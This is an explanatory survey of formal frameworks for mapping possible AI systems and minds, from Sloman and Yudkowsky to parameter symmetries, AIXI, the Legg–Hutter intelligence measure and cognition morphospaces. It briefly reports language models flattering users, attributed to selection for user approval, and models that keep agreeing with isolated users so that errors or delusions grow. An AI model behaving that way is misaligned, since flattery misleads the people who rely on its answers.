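# Formal frameworks for mapping the space of possible AI systems and making them legible

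## Why researchers want a map of possible AI systems

A formal framework for mapping AI systems is a mathematical description that gives each system a place in a common space, including systems that nobody has built. A reader can infer some of a system's properties from its place. Philosophers, biologists, mathematicians and AI safety researchers have all proposed such frameworks, but they disagree about what the space consists of, and no proposal has become standard. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) still see no unified way to compare natural and artificial forms of cognition.

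Researchers want a map mainly because engineers, safety researchers and governments have to make decisions about AI systems that do not exist yet, and nearly everything known about AI comes from the few kinds built so far. A map would help them judge how much of that knowledge applies to new kinds.

### Models, systems and agents

Most AI systems today are built around a *model*, a program that turns an input into a prediction, a classification, or new text or imagery. The leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces negative totals with zero.

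Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −4 and constant 1. For inputs 3 and 1, the total is (2 × 3) + (−4 × 1) + 1 = 3, and the neuron outputs 3. For inputs 1 and 2, the total is (2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) + 1 = −5, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. These outputs are called *activations*. They depend on the input, while the weights and the constant, called *parameters*, stay fixed. A whole layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights, b is the list of constants, f is the fixed rule that turns totals into outputs, and h is the list of activations. Large models have many billions of parameters.

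The *architecture* is the plan of the parts and their connections. It specifies the number of layers, which feeds into which, and the fixed rules, and it exists before any parameter has a useful value. Most of the strongest general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention mechanism gives some parts of an input more influence than others, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning.

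*Training* sets a model's parameters, usually starting from random values. The training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses huge collections of text, images or audio. Post-training then adapts the model to its intended use, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and makes similar ones more likely.

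Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges while deeper layers pick out faces, although no programmer specified either. It also defines *emergent capabilities* as abilities that appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Suppose a map used architecture, training data and computing power as its coordinates. Every existing model would have an exact position, but that position would still leave open some of the things people most want to know about the model.

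AI models are rarely used without other software. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A *system* is a complete AI, whether a trained model by itself or a model with its tools, memory and surrounding software.

Some systems are *agents*. The roboticist Murray Shanahan defines an agent as a program or robot that interacts with an environment, and places it between sensory input and action, where it decides how to respond to what it perceives. It may or may not have a body (Shanahan, 2018, *The Space of Possible Minds*). An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every history of inputs the agent might receive. A thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat when the room is below 19 degrees, otherwise do nothing. The policy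 of an agent built on a language model depends on billions of parameters and all the software around them, and nobody has written it down. Two agents that work quite differently inside can also have the same policy, which is one reason it takes some care to say when two systems are the same.

### From a dividing line to a space

The idea of arranging minds in a space goes back at least to 1984, when the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Sloman objected to asking which things have minds and which do not. Ball (2022) quotes his examples at length in *The Book of Minds*: adults differ from infants and from one another, humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and two identical computers behave quite differently when they run different programs. No single boundary sorts all these cases. Sloman also rejected a sliding scale: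 "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy." He expected the space to have many divisions and many extremes, with thermostats and engine speed controllers at one of them.

He might expect breaks because programs have them. Adding one instruction can give a program an ability it lacked entirely, such as storing a result for later use, and there is no halfway version of the instruction. If minds resemble programs in this respect, a single score for intelligence would hide most of the structure.

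*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes Sloman's two-level plan for studying the space of possible minds. At the descriptive level, researchers would survey what different minds can do, including internal feats such as recognising a face. At the exploratory level, they would explain those abilities by asking which mechanisms produce them, using *virtual machines*, machines that exist as running software, as their models. Sloman's later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* also calls for a study of niches, the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet.

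Sloman proposed a research programme but gave no rule for measuring how far apart two minds are. He told Ball that others had largely ignored his ideas. Ball thinks the paper had more influence than that, because several leading AI researchers credit it with a catalytic effect, but he too thinks the mapping has barely begun.

Shanahan is among those who took up the phrase. He includes in the space all animals on Earth, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but didn't, and every AI that anyone might build. He wants to know which properties must occur together. In humans, awareness of one's surroundings comes with emotion and the capacity to suffer, but an engineer might build something that had the awareness without either of the others. Researchers can't learn from humans alone whether these properties must occur together, because in humans they almost always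 do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the same idea as a warning. The diagram in Yudkowsky (2008), *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, is a set of nested regions. A tiny dot contains all humans. It sits inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are smarter than people but still recognisably people. Next come a larger region of posthuman minds that these might grow into and then the sphere of minds in general. The sphere lies within a wider space of optimisation processes, which would include natural selection because it finds complex designs without having a mind. Yudkowsky concludes that "AI" does not name a natural class. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells both use the molecular machine ATP synthase.

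Yudkowsky argues against sweeping claims about minds by counting the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that *all* minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *some* mind does it has that many chances to be true. He thinks people make sweeping claims anyway because they imagine themselves in the mind's place and report what they would do. This works tolerably well among humans. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that one can safely assume a stranger has ordinary emotions and senses and speaks a language, because human ancestors all faced similar pressures, but an arbitrary AI need not share that history.

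The warning against projecting human traits seems right, but the number of possible minds supports less than it appears to. The size of the space does not by itself rule out a general theory, because some claims hold for every program. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Yudkowsky leaves room for such claims, since he speaks only of logically consistent properties. A more serious problem is that the number of possible minds doesn't show which ones people are likely to build. Most of the strongest models share the transformer architecture, and language models learn from human writing, so the systems that people build may form a much tighter cluster than the sphere suggests. Nobody measured the distances in the sphere, either, and a shared enzyme is poor evidence of how alike two minds are.

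In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy locates minds according to what shaped them. He describes animal intelligence as a single point or a small cloud, produced by survival and reproduction in a dangerous world. Large language models are shaped by imitation of human text, then by reinforcement learning on tasks, then by commercial tests of what keeps users coming back. Karpathy attributes their flattery to selection for user approval. He sees their ability as uneven across tasks because a single failed task doesn't eliminate a language model, as it might an animal. He adds that the models keep some kinship with us through the human material they learn from, so the two kinds of intelligence are not fully separate.

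This argument infers a system's properties from its position, which is what a map is for. But users and researchers had noticed both the flattery and the unevenness long before he wrote, so the account explains known facts and has not yet predicted new ones. It would do so if it named a trait that nobody had looked for and that later turned up. More elaborate frameworks should meet the same standard by predicting something about a system that their makers did not use to build the framework.

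### Systems and maps

Safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI, but many of the systems that worry them most do not exist, so they cannot experiment on them. Even with existing systems, observers interpret behaviour through their own theories and past experience, and often do not understand how a system's parts combine to produce it. It therefore helps to distinguish the space of possible systems, which is vast and mostly unbuilt, from the *maps* people use to think about it. A map is a description that assigns systems a place and lets people draw conclusions about them from that place.

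Some familiar theories and records are maps in this sense. Evolutionary theory is a map of what natural selection has produced. Expected utility theory, which describes an agent that chooses the action whose outcomes it values most on average, is a map of ideal choosers, which may or may not include future AI. A record of how engineers built and trained one model, if detailed enough for others to repeat the work, is a map of a single point in the space of possible systems.

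Much safety research takes ideas developed for one kind of system and applies them to another kind, which researchers hope includes the dangerous ones. Decision theory began as an idealised account of human choice, and researchers now apply it to hypothetical machines. Experimenters develop methods on current models and hope they will work on later ones. In each case, the ideas may depend on some unnoticed feature of the original systems that the new ones lack. For example, a driving examiner can watch a candidate for half an hour and reasonably infer how the candidate will drive for years, because candidates share human eyesight, human reflexes and a fear of crashing. Watching driving software for half an hour justifies a much weaker inference. Disagreements about what "AI" will do also often arise because people have different kinds of system in mind or use different frameworks to describe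 the same kind.

A map suited to this work should have at least four properties.

- *Generality*: it covers a large part of the space, ideally including wherever future systems turn out to lie.
- *Precision*: it gives detail about the systems it covers.
- *Accuracy*: the detail is correct.
- *Usefulness*: it helps people find a way from the present situation to one they want.

Descriptions of AI systems trade off generality against precision. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting messages, is very general. Its limits apply to brains, telephone lines and neural networks alike, so they give little guidance on how to make a particular network safe. The most precise description is a record detailed enough to reproduce one model. Researchers can use it to rebuild and test that model, but they can't draw conclusions about the model's successor from the record alone.

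The severity of the trade-off between generality and precision depends on what is being mapped. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the atomic weight and density of an undiscovered element. Gallium was discovered four years later, and both values were close to his predictions. The table could be both general and precise because a few regularities govern how elements behave. Whether AI systems have such regularities is an open empirical question, and much of the disagreement between frameworks is about whether to look for them in the architecture, the trained parameters, behaviour, or the pressures of training.

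Maps of AI also face a difficulty that Mendeleev's did not, since people use them to decide what to build. The clearest example is scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. They encouraged developers to build ever larger models. But by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, gains were coming increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A map that placed systems by their number of parameters would therefore have become less informative.

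Any proposed framework raises two questions. The first is which of a system's properties we can infer from its place on the map, how reliably, and whether the inferences hold for systems unlike those used to build the map. The second is who can read it. A model's architecture and complete list of parameters determine what it will compute on any input, yet no one can tell from billions of numbers whether the model will mislead its users. Understanding a system also requires access as well as skill. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally. A description that is useful to an engineer with full access may therefore be useless to a regulator, so a claim that a system is *legible* has to specify the reader, the fact to be worked out and the effort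 it takes.

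## What counts as one system, and when two systems are the same

To build a space of systems, a researcher has to decide what a single point is and when two descriptions refer to the same point. To support predictions, the space also needs a distance, so that people can use a finding about one system to infer something about nearby systems, or a measure of how common each kind of system is. These decisions settle some much-debated questions in advance, including whether there are infinitely many possible minds.

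The rule for when two systems are the same is normally an *equivalence relation*. Every system is equivalent to itself; if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A; and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Such a relation divides all systems into non-overlapping groups, and each group can serve as one point.

### Candidates for a point

| Point | What it makes visible | What it hides |
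|---|---|---|
| Program | Every instruction, and so speed and memory use | That differently written programs may do the same thing |
| Input-output function | All behaviour | Speed, cost and internal workings |
| Parameter setting | Exactly what one trained model computes, and how | That many settings compute the same function; all surrounding software |
| Architecture | Size, connections, cost of running | Everything the model learned |
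| Training recipe | The choices developers make: data, objective, computing power | Which of the possible trained models came out |
| Deployed system | Tools, memory and permissions | Which part is responsible for a behaviour |

An architecture and a parameter setting together determine a program, and the program determines an input-output function. But networks with different architectures can compute the same function (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). When engineers prune a network, they look for a smaller one that does so. Two runs of the same training recipe usually end at different parameters because they start from different random values, so a recipe does not usually identify a single program.

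The boundary of a deployed system is the hardest to define. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) measures an algorithm together with its hardware, because the hardware affects how well the algorithm performs. Tools and memory make the boundary less clear. If a model keeps notes in a file that other people can edit, the file could belong to the system or to its environment. But a map that left out all of this and showed only models would put two companies' products in the same place if they ran the same model, even if only one product could make payments.

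### One function, many parameter settings

Treating each parameter setting as a separate point counts the same function many times. In a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons between its inputs and its output, each neuron computes a number, and the output is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Swapping two neurons along with their weights only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. The 10 neurons can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and unless some neurons are identical, each ordering is a different parameter setting for the same function.

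Rescaling adds infinitely many more parameter settings with the same behaviour if the units replace negative totals with zero, a rule known as ReLU. The neuron in the earlier example, with weights 2 and −4 and constant 1, outputs 3 when its inputs are 3 and 1. If its outgoing weight is 6, it contributes 18 to the final sum. Tripling its incoming weights and constant gives weights 6 and −12 and constant 3, so its output for the same inputs becomes (6 × 3) + (−12 × 1) + 3 = 9. Cutting the outgoing weight from 6 to 2 then keeps the contribution at 18. For inputs 1 and 2, the total changes from −5 to −15, and ReLU turns both into 0. Any positive factor α can replace 3. In the notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weight a become αw, αb and a/α. With two inputs and one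 output, the network has 41 parameters, and each of its 10 units has a free scaling factor, so 10 of the 41 dimensions make no difference to behaviour.

Reordering and rescaling are examples of a *symmetry*, a change to an object that leaves a chosen property of it the same. Here the object is the list of parameters and the property is the function they compute. Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse, so "some symmetry turns this parameter setting into that one" is an equivalence relation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also defines weaker symmetries, which preserve the output only on certain data or preserve only the average error. Two models that differ by a weaker symmetry could pass the same test and still behave differently on inputs outside it.

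The architecture determines which symmetries exist. Rescaling is not a symmetry for tanh, an S-shaped rule that older networks often used in place of ReLU, but flipping the sign of everything that enters and leaves a tanh unit leaves the network's function unchanged. Ten tanh units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of flips, which combine with the possible orderings of the units to give about 3.7 billion settings per function. In a transformer, the attention mechanism consists of parallel units called heads, which can be reordered freely. Within a head, the original design uses two tables of weights that affect the output only through their product, so a change to one table can cancel a change to the other. For a head that works with lists of 64 numbers, the equivalent settings form a family with 64² = 4,096 dimensions.

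These known symmetries account for all the redundancy in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, apart from special cases, but deeper networks can also have *hidden symmetries*. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated the probability that a randomly initialized network has none. It fell towards 0 as the networks got deeper and rose towards 1 as they got wider. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) built networks that have hidden redundancy even though no pair of neighbouring layers does, so checking layer by layer can miss it. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, but the same paper gives a fast algorithm that decides this for typical parameter settings in one class of networks with two hidden layers.

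Redundancy also makes distance in parameter space a poor measure of how different two networks are. Rescaling a unit by a factor of 1,000 moves the network far through parameter space without changing what it does. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the reordering and rescaling symmetries made it easier to move in a straight line between trained networks without a large rise in error. Some of the apparent distance between the networks had come from the arbitrary order and scale of their units.

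Measuring distance by outputs avoids that problem, but it can place two models close together even when they represent their inputs in dissimilar ways. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the models assign almost the same probabilities to outputs, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Same outputs, different internals

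Two networks can have identical outputs but very different internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces one picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each hidden neuron also produces a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds the final picture.

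In one example from Kumar and colleagues, two networks draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary training to make the other reproduce that image. The evolved network was close to modular. The trained one split information that belonged together into disconnected pieces and mixed things that should have been separate, so that they affected each other. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing one meaningful feature of an image while preserving the rest.

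The two skull networks compute the same function from inputs to outputs, so they are a single point in a space of such functions. They count as two systems for anyone planning to train them further, because the same small adjustment affects each differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. It is uncertain how far the finding extends, since it comes from tiny networks that each draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues offer its extension to large language models as a hypothesis. Nobody can check all of a large model's inputs, so for two such models "identical outputs" means identical on the inputs somebody tried.

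A natural compromise would be to count two systems as the same when they use the same algorithm. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky places algorithms between programs and functions. For example, many programs implement mergesort, and mergesort and quicksort both compute the same function, sorting a list. Yanofsky concedes that deciding whether two programs are "essentially the same" is subjective.

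Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, while modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder. For 1,000 and 1, Euclid's method needs 999 subtractions and the modern version needs a single division. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but someone programming a slow device has good reason to treat them as different.

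Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm can fail to be an equivalence relation. Quicksort picks an element of the list as a pivot and divides the other elements into those above and below it. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five elements instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually takes the median of the entire list, which is almost as much work as sorting it. Each version counts as the same as the next, but the first and last do not count as the same, so the relation is not transitive.

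The same argument applies to architectures and training recipes, since engineers can change them a little at a time. One response is to use several rules of sameness. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of equivalence relations, each of which captures sameness to some degree. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Blass and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function, derived from chains of changes that preserve that function. A distance suits a map better, because many small steps can add up to a large distance without paradox.

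### Yampolskiy's minds as integers

Yampolskiy treats each point in the space of minds as a program. He argues that if minds are physical processes, software can simulate them accurately, so the space of minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when run. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s and therefore an integer. He draws several conclusions about the space from this, and most of them depend on which rule he uses to decide whether two minds are the same.

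His proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying it and changing the favourite number to N + 1 gives another mind, and this step can be repeated without end. His second proof uses delays. One mind pauses for a nanosecond after each computational step, the next for two nanoseconds, and so on. Both proofs are valid if any difference in knowledge or speed makes a new mind. If minds with the same abilities count as one, the favourite-number series contains only one mind, and if timing doesn't matter, so does the series of delays. The favourite-number proof also needs unlimited memory, because larger numbers take more bits to store and any given computer can hold only finitely many different programs.

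Yampolskiy also argues that there is a smallest mind but no largest, apart from physical limits on computers. A smallest one must exist simply because every non-empty set of positive integers has a smallest member, and which mind it is depends on how one encodes programs as integers. His candidate is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, such as one he cites with only 22 instructions. Such a machine has no knowledge of any environment until someone gives it a program, so it hardly meets his own definition of a mind as an intelligence with knowledge of its surroundings.

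He also argues that humans could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has finitely many states and those minds have far more. But understanding something doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A counter with enough digits has more states than a human brain, yet a person can understand it by learning its only rule, which is to add one. The argument shows at most that a person couldn't keep track of every state of a larger mind.

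To check whether a copy of a mind is faithful, Yampolskiy suggests a text-only test in which the original asks the copy about things only the original would know, such as passwords and recent dreams. In another version, a third party checks that both always give the same answers. Both tests compare the minds' input-output functions, but only on the questions asked. The slow and fast minds that he counted as different would pass if the examiner ignored response times. He therefore uses a finer rule to count minds than to compare them. Both rules are defensible, but a result he proves under one doesn't carry over to the other.

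We also can't infer how common any kind of mind is from the fact that there are infinitely many possible minds. Every integer can't have the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. The same is true of programs, since they can be numbered. Some programs must therefore get more weight than others, and the best-developed proposal gives more weight to short ones.

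### Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed like this because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute K exactly for every string.

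The definition depends on a *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates from one language to the other, and this length is the same for every string. This result is the invariance theorem.

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, uses program length to make predictions. It gives each program whose output matches the data so far a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and predicts the continuation with the most total weight. For example, the rules 2k and 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 both fit the data 2, 4, 6, 8. The first predicts 10 next and the second predicts 58, but the second takes longer to write down and so gets less weight. If some program generates a sequence of bits,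 the number of wrong predictions stays below a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Using a different reference machine changes that bound only by a constant.

*AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the idea from predicting to acting. At each step the agent considers all computable environments that fit its history, weights the simpler ones more heavily, calculates the expected future reward of every course of action, and picks the best. Nobody can build AIXI, because the calculation is uncomputable, but it serves as a theoretical ideal. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that even this ideal agent begins with no particular knowledge of Earth, so it would be unsafe to ride in a car that it drives. A specialised driving system would do better on roads but worse in almost all other environments.

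### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a score for any agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent's policy, the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One of complexity 10 counts about a thousand times as much as one of complexity 20.

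Legg and Hutter work out how some simple agents compare. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that only keeps a table of which action has paid off after each observation scores higher. One that remembers two steps back scores higher again, since it can learn to alternate between two actions. Planning two steps ahead helps further, for instance in a game where an agent must climb a slide for no reward before it is rewarded for sliding down. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall.

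The resulting map covers every possible agent but has only one dimension, so an agent's position on it doesn't show what the agent is good at. A high score does imply good results in most simple environments, but only because the score is a sum of those results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the score can't be computed exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it.

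The measure also treats each policy as a single point, so it can't distinguish an elegant program from a gigantic table of ready-made answers that behaves the same way. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think what matters is how well a system works. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rival measure that distinguishes the two even when their outputs match. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decision-making across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason for the measure's weights. Hibbard's car example supports this objection somewhat, since the environments people care about are rarely the simplest ones.

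### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be arbitrarily large without restrictions on the machine.

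Suppose, for example, that in one environment an agent that starts with action A gets the maximum reward forever, and an agent that starts with action B gets none. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and shares the rest among all the others. Under that weighting, every agent that starts with A scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with B scores below 0.001. An AIXI built for another machine therefore scores near the bottom if it happens to start with B.

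Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI itself perform badly. Their argument works for any computable policy that earns at least a little reward, such as doing nothing. An environment can look ordinary while the agent follows this policy, then cut off all reward forever once it deviates. A suitable machine gives this trap so much weight that AIXI never deviates, so it never gets evidence that the trap isn't real. It follows that an AIXI built for one machine can get close to the minimum intelligence score on another, and that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

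The invariance theorem doesn't help here because it only bounds the difference in K by a constant, and a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. A predictor can overcome bad starting weights because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. But an agent's actions determine which data it gets, so bad weights can stop it from ever collecting the evidence against them.

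Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that would rule out such machines. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he wanted proved not to exist. Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard one. As Leike observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this moves the problem to the choice of the standard. The restriction might also exclude few machines. A machine that traps AIXI in a policy whenever the expected reward stays above one in a thousand needs only about 10 extra bits to run the programs of the normal machine. Translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

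*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) offers two replies. The first is that dependence on the machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess ability can choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. The second is to require symmetry between reward and punishment, so that an agent that treats every reward as a punishment, and every punishment as a reward, gets the negative of the original agent's score. An agent that does nothing ignores rewards, so swapping them with punishments leaves it unchanged. Its score must then equal its own negative, which is only possible if the score is zero. This removes the most embarrassing of Leike and Hutter's examples. A symmetric machine can still favour chess, as long as it gives each chess environment the same weight as the same environment with rewards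 and punishments swapped. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defends symmetry as a desirable property and finds that other desirable properties remain elusive.

Other measures that rely on Kolmogorov complexity have a similar problem. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that a central quantity in his definition depends heavily on the programming language because of the supposedly harmless constant.

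The Legg–Hutter formula is therefore best read as a family of rankings, one for each reference machine, and choosing a machine means choosing which environments matter. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* makes that choice explicit by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a stated weight. The measure is no longer universal, but readers can see the weights and dispute them. They can also keep each system's scores separate instead of adding them up, which distinguishes a system that is good at chess but bad at driving from one with the opposite strengths, even though the two could have the same total.

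## Taxonomies that place systems along chosen dimensions

A taxonomy can place each system along several chosen dimensions instead of giving it a single score. This can be done with any collection of systems, so it takes some care to tell whether a taxonomy supports predictions or only sorts the systems. Three conditions seem necessary for prediction.

- The axes are measurable, so two people with the same access to a system would place it at roughly the same point.
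- The axes do not restate one another. A model's number of parameters and the size of the file that stores them are two measurements but hardly two axes.
- A reader can infer from a system's position some property that nobody used to place it there.

The Technium's *A Taxonomy of Minds* lists 29 kinds of mind, including very fast human minds, minds that can clone themselves, and minds that can design greater minds. It presents the list as rough notes in no order. The kinds overlap, since a very fast human mind might also be able to clone itself. The list may help people think of possibilities, but they can't learn anything further about a mind by putting it under one of the headings.

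In *I-Con*, Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025) proved that many machine-learning methods with separate histories minimise the same quantity, then arranged 23 methods in a table. For each item in a dataset, such a method compares two lists of probabilities, p and q. Both give the probability that each other item is a neighbour, but p is based on the training signal and q on the representation the model has learned. Training minimises the average of Σ p log(p/q) over the items, which is zero when the lists agree. For example, if an image is compared with three others, and p is (½, ½, 0) while q is (¼, ¼, ½), the sum for that image is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

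A method's column in the table depends on how it defines p, and its row on how it defines q. One of the empty cells would combine the idea from contrastive learning that altered copies of a picture are neighbours with the clusters of k-means, an old method for sorting data into groups. Alshammari and colleagues wrote down the method for that cell and tested it, without using the labels, on ImageNet, a set of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. With refinements adapted from related methods, it grouped 64.75 per cent of the pictures correctly, against 58.62 per cent for the best earlier method on the same pre-trained network. A baseline without the refinements reached 63.03 per cent, but on a smaller network it scored 55.51 per cent, below the earlier method's 56.84.

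The table gave an exact formula for an untried method, but only the experiment showed how well the method worked. Mendeleev could predict more from his table, because he used gallium's position to work out its density. The machine-learning table also covers training objectives rather than complete systems, which are much harder to describe with two choices.

### Morphospaces and cognition spaces

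Biologists have long placed organisms in a *morphospace*, a space whose axes are features of form. *Extinction and morphospace occupation* gives David Raup's work on shells as the classic example. Raup described coiled shells with four numbers: the shape of the opening, how fast the coil widens, how far the opening shifts along the axis of coiling, and how far it is from that axis. Anyone can draw the shell that a set of these numbers describes, even if no animal has ever grown it. Most morphospaces lack this advantage because researchers derive the axes from measurements of a sample.

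Solé and colleagues apply the idea to cognition, which they treat as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They build three spaces and look at where known systems fall in them, hoping to avoid arguments about definitions.

| Space | Axes | Some occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Aneural (no neurons) | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids, robots made of living cells |
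| Neural | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Insect colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Human–AI hybrid | Cognitive complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange | Expert systems, companion robots, language models |

They describe all three spaces as non-metric, meaning that systems have positions relative to one another but no measured distances between them. For the third space, the text names the axes listed in the table, but the caption of the accompanying diagram replaces human feedback control with human cognitive complexity. The two can differ, since an expert who accepts everything a model suggests has high cognitive complexity but exercises little control.

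Solé and colleagues classify language models used as collaborators as *co-operative hybrids*, in which person and AI are both cognitively complex and the exchange between them is moderate or low. Tighter coupling would make the pair an *integrated hybrid*. A hybrid is regulated if the person can still monitor and correct the joint behaviour, and dysregulated if the person has become isolated or over-attached to a model that keeps agreeing with them, in which case errors or delusions can grow. The same model can therefore fall into different categories with different users.

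In the neural space, animals range widely in agency, whereas artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Solé and colleagues define agency through survival. Let V measure how far a system is from breaking down, given its own state and its environment's. The expected total of V over a period T, if the system follows policy π, is

J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt],

and agency is the size of the change in J when π changes, |∂J/∂π|. A bacterium that stops swimming towards food soon starves, so its agency is high. A chess program stays on the disk whether it wins or loses, so its agency is close to zero.

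This is the most precise axis in the three spaces, though Solé and colleagues place systems on it by judgement and give no computed values. Their formula also conflicts with their prose in some cases. For example, a trading program might pay for its own server and shut down when its money runs out. If V is the money left, the formula gives the program substantial agency because its choices strongly affect its survival. But its owner chose its goal and can restart it from a copy, which are two of the reasons Solé and colleagues give for rating artificial systems low.

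### The argument from empty regions

In all three spaces the known systems form clusters with large empty regions, or voids, between them. Solé and colleagues treat the voids as evidence about what limits cognition. Their argument seems to have these steps:

1. The chosen axes capture what matters about cognitive systems.
2. Known systems cluster on those axes and leave large regions empty.
3. If nothing had kept systems out of those regions, known systems would be spread more evenly.
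4. Therefore something did, whether the contingencies of evolution, physical constraints or the limits of design.

The second step is weaker than it looks because the spaces do not define distances between systems. If an axis only ranks systems, whoever draws the diagram can place neighbours in the ranking close together or far apart, making the gap between them smaller or larger. We can still say that no known system combines a high rank on one axis with a low rank on another, but not that the region where such systems would fall is large.

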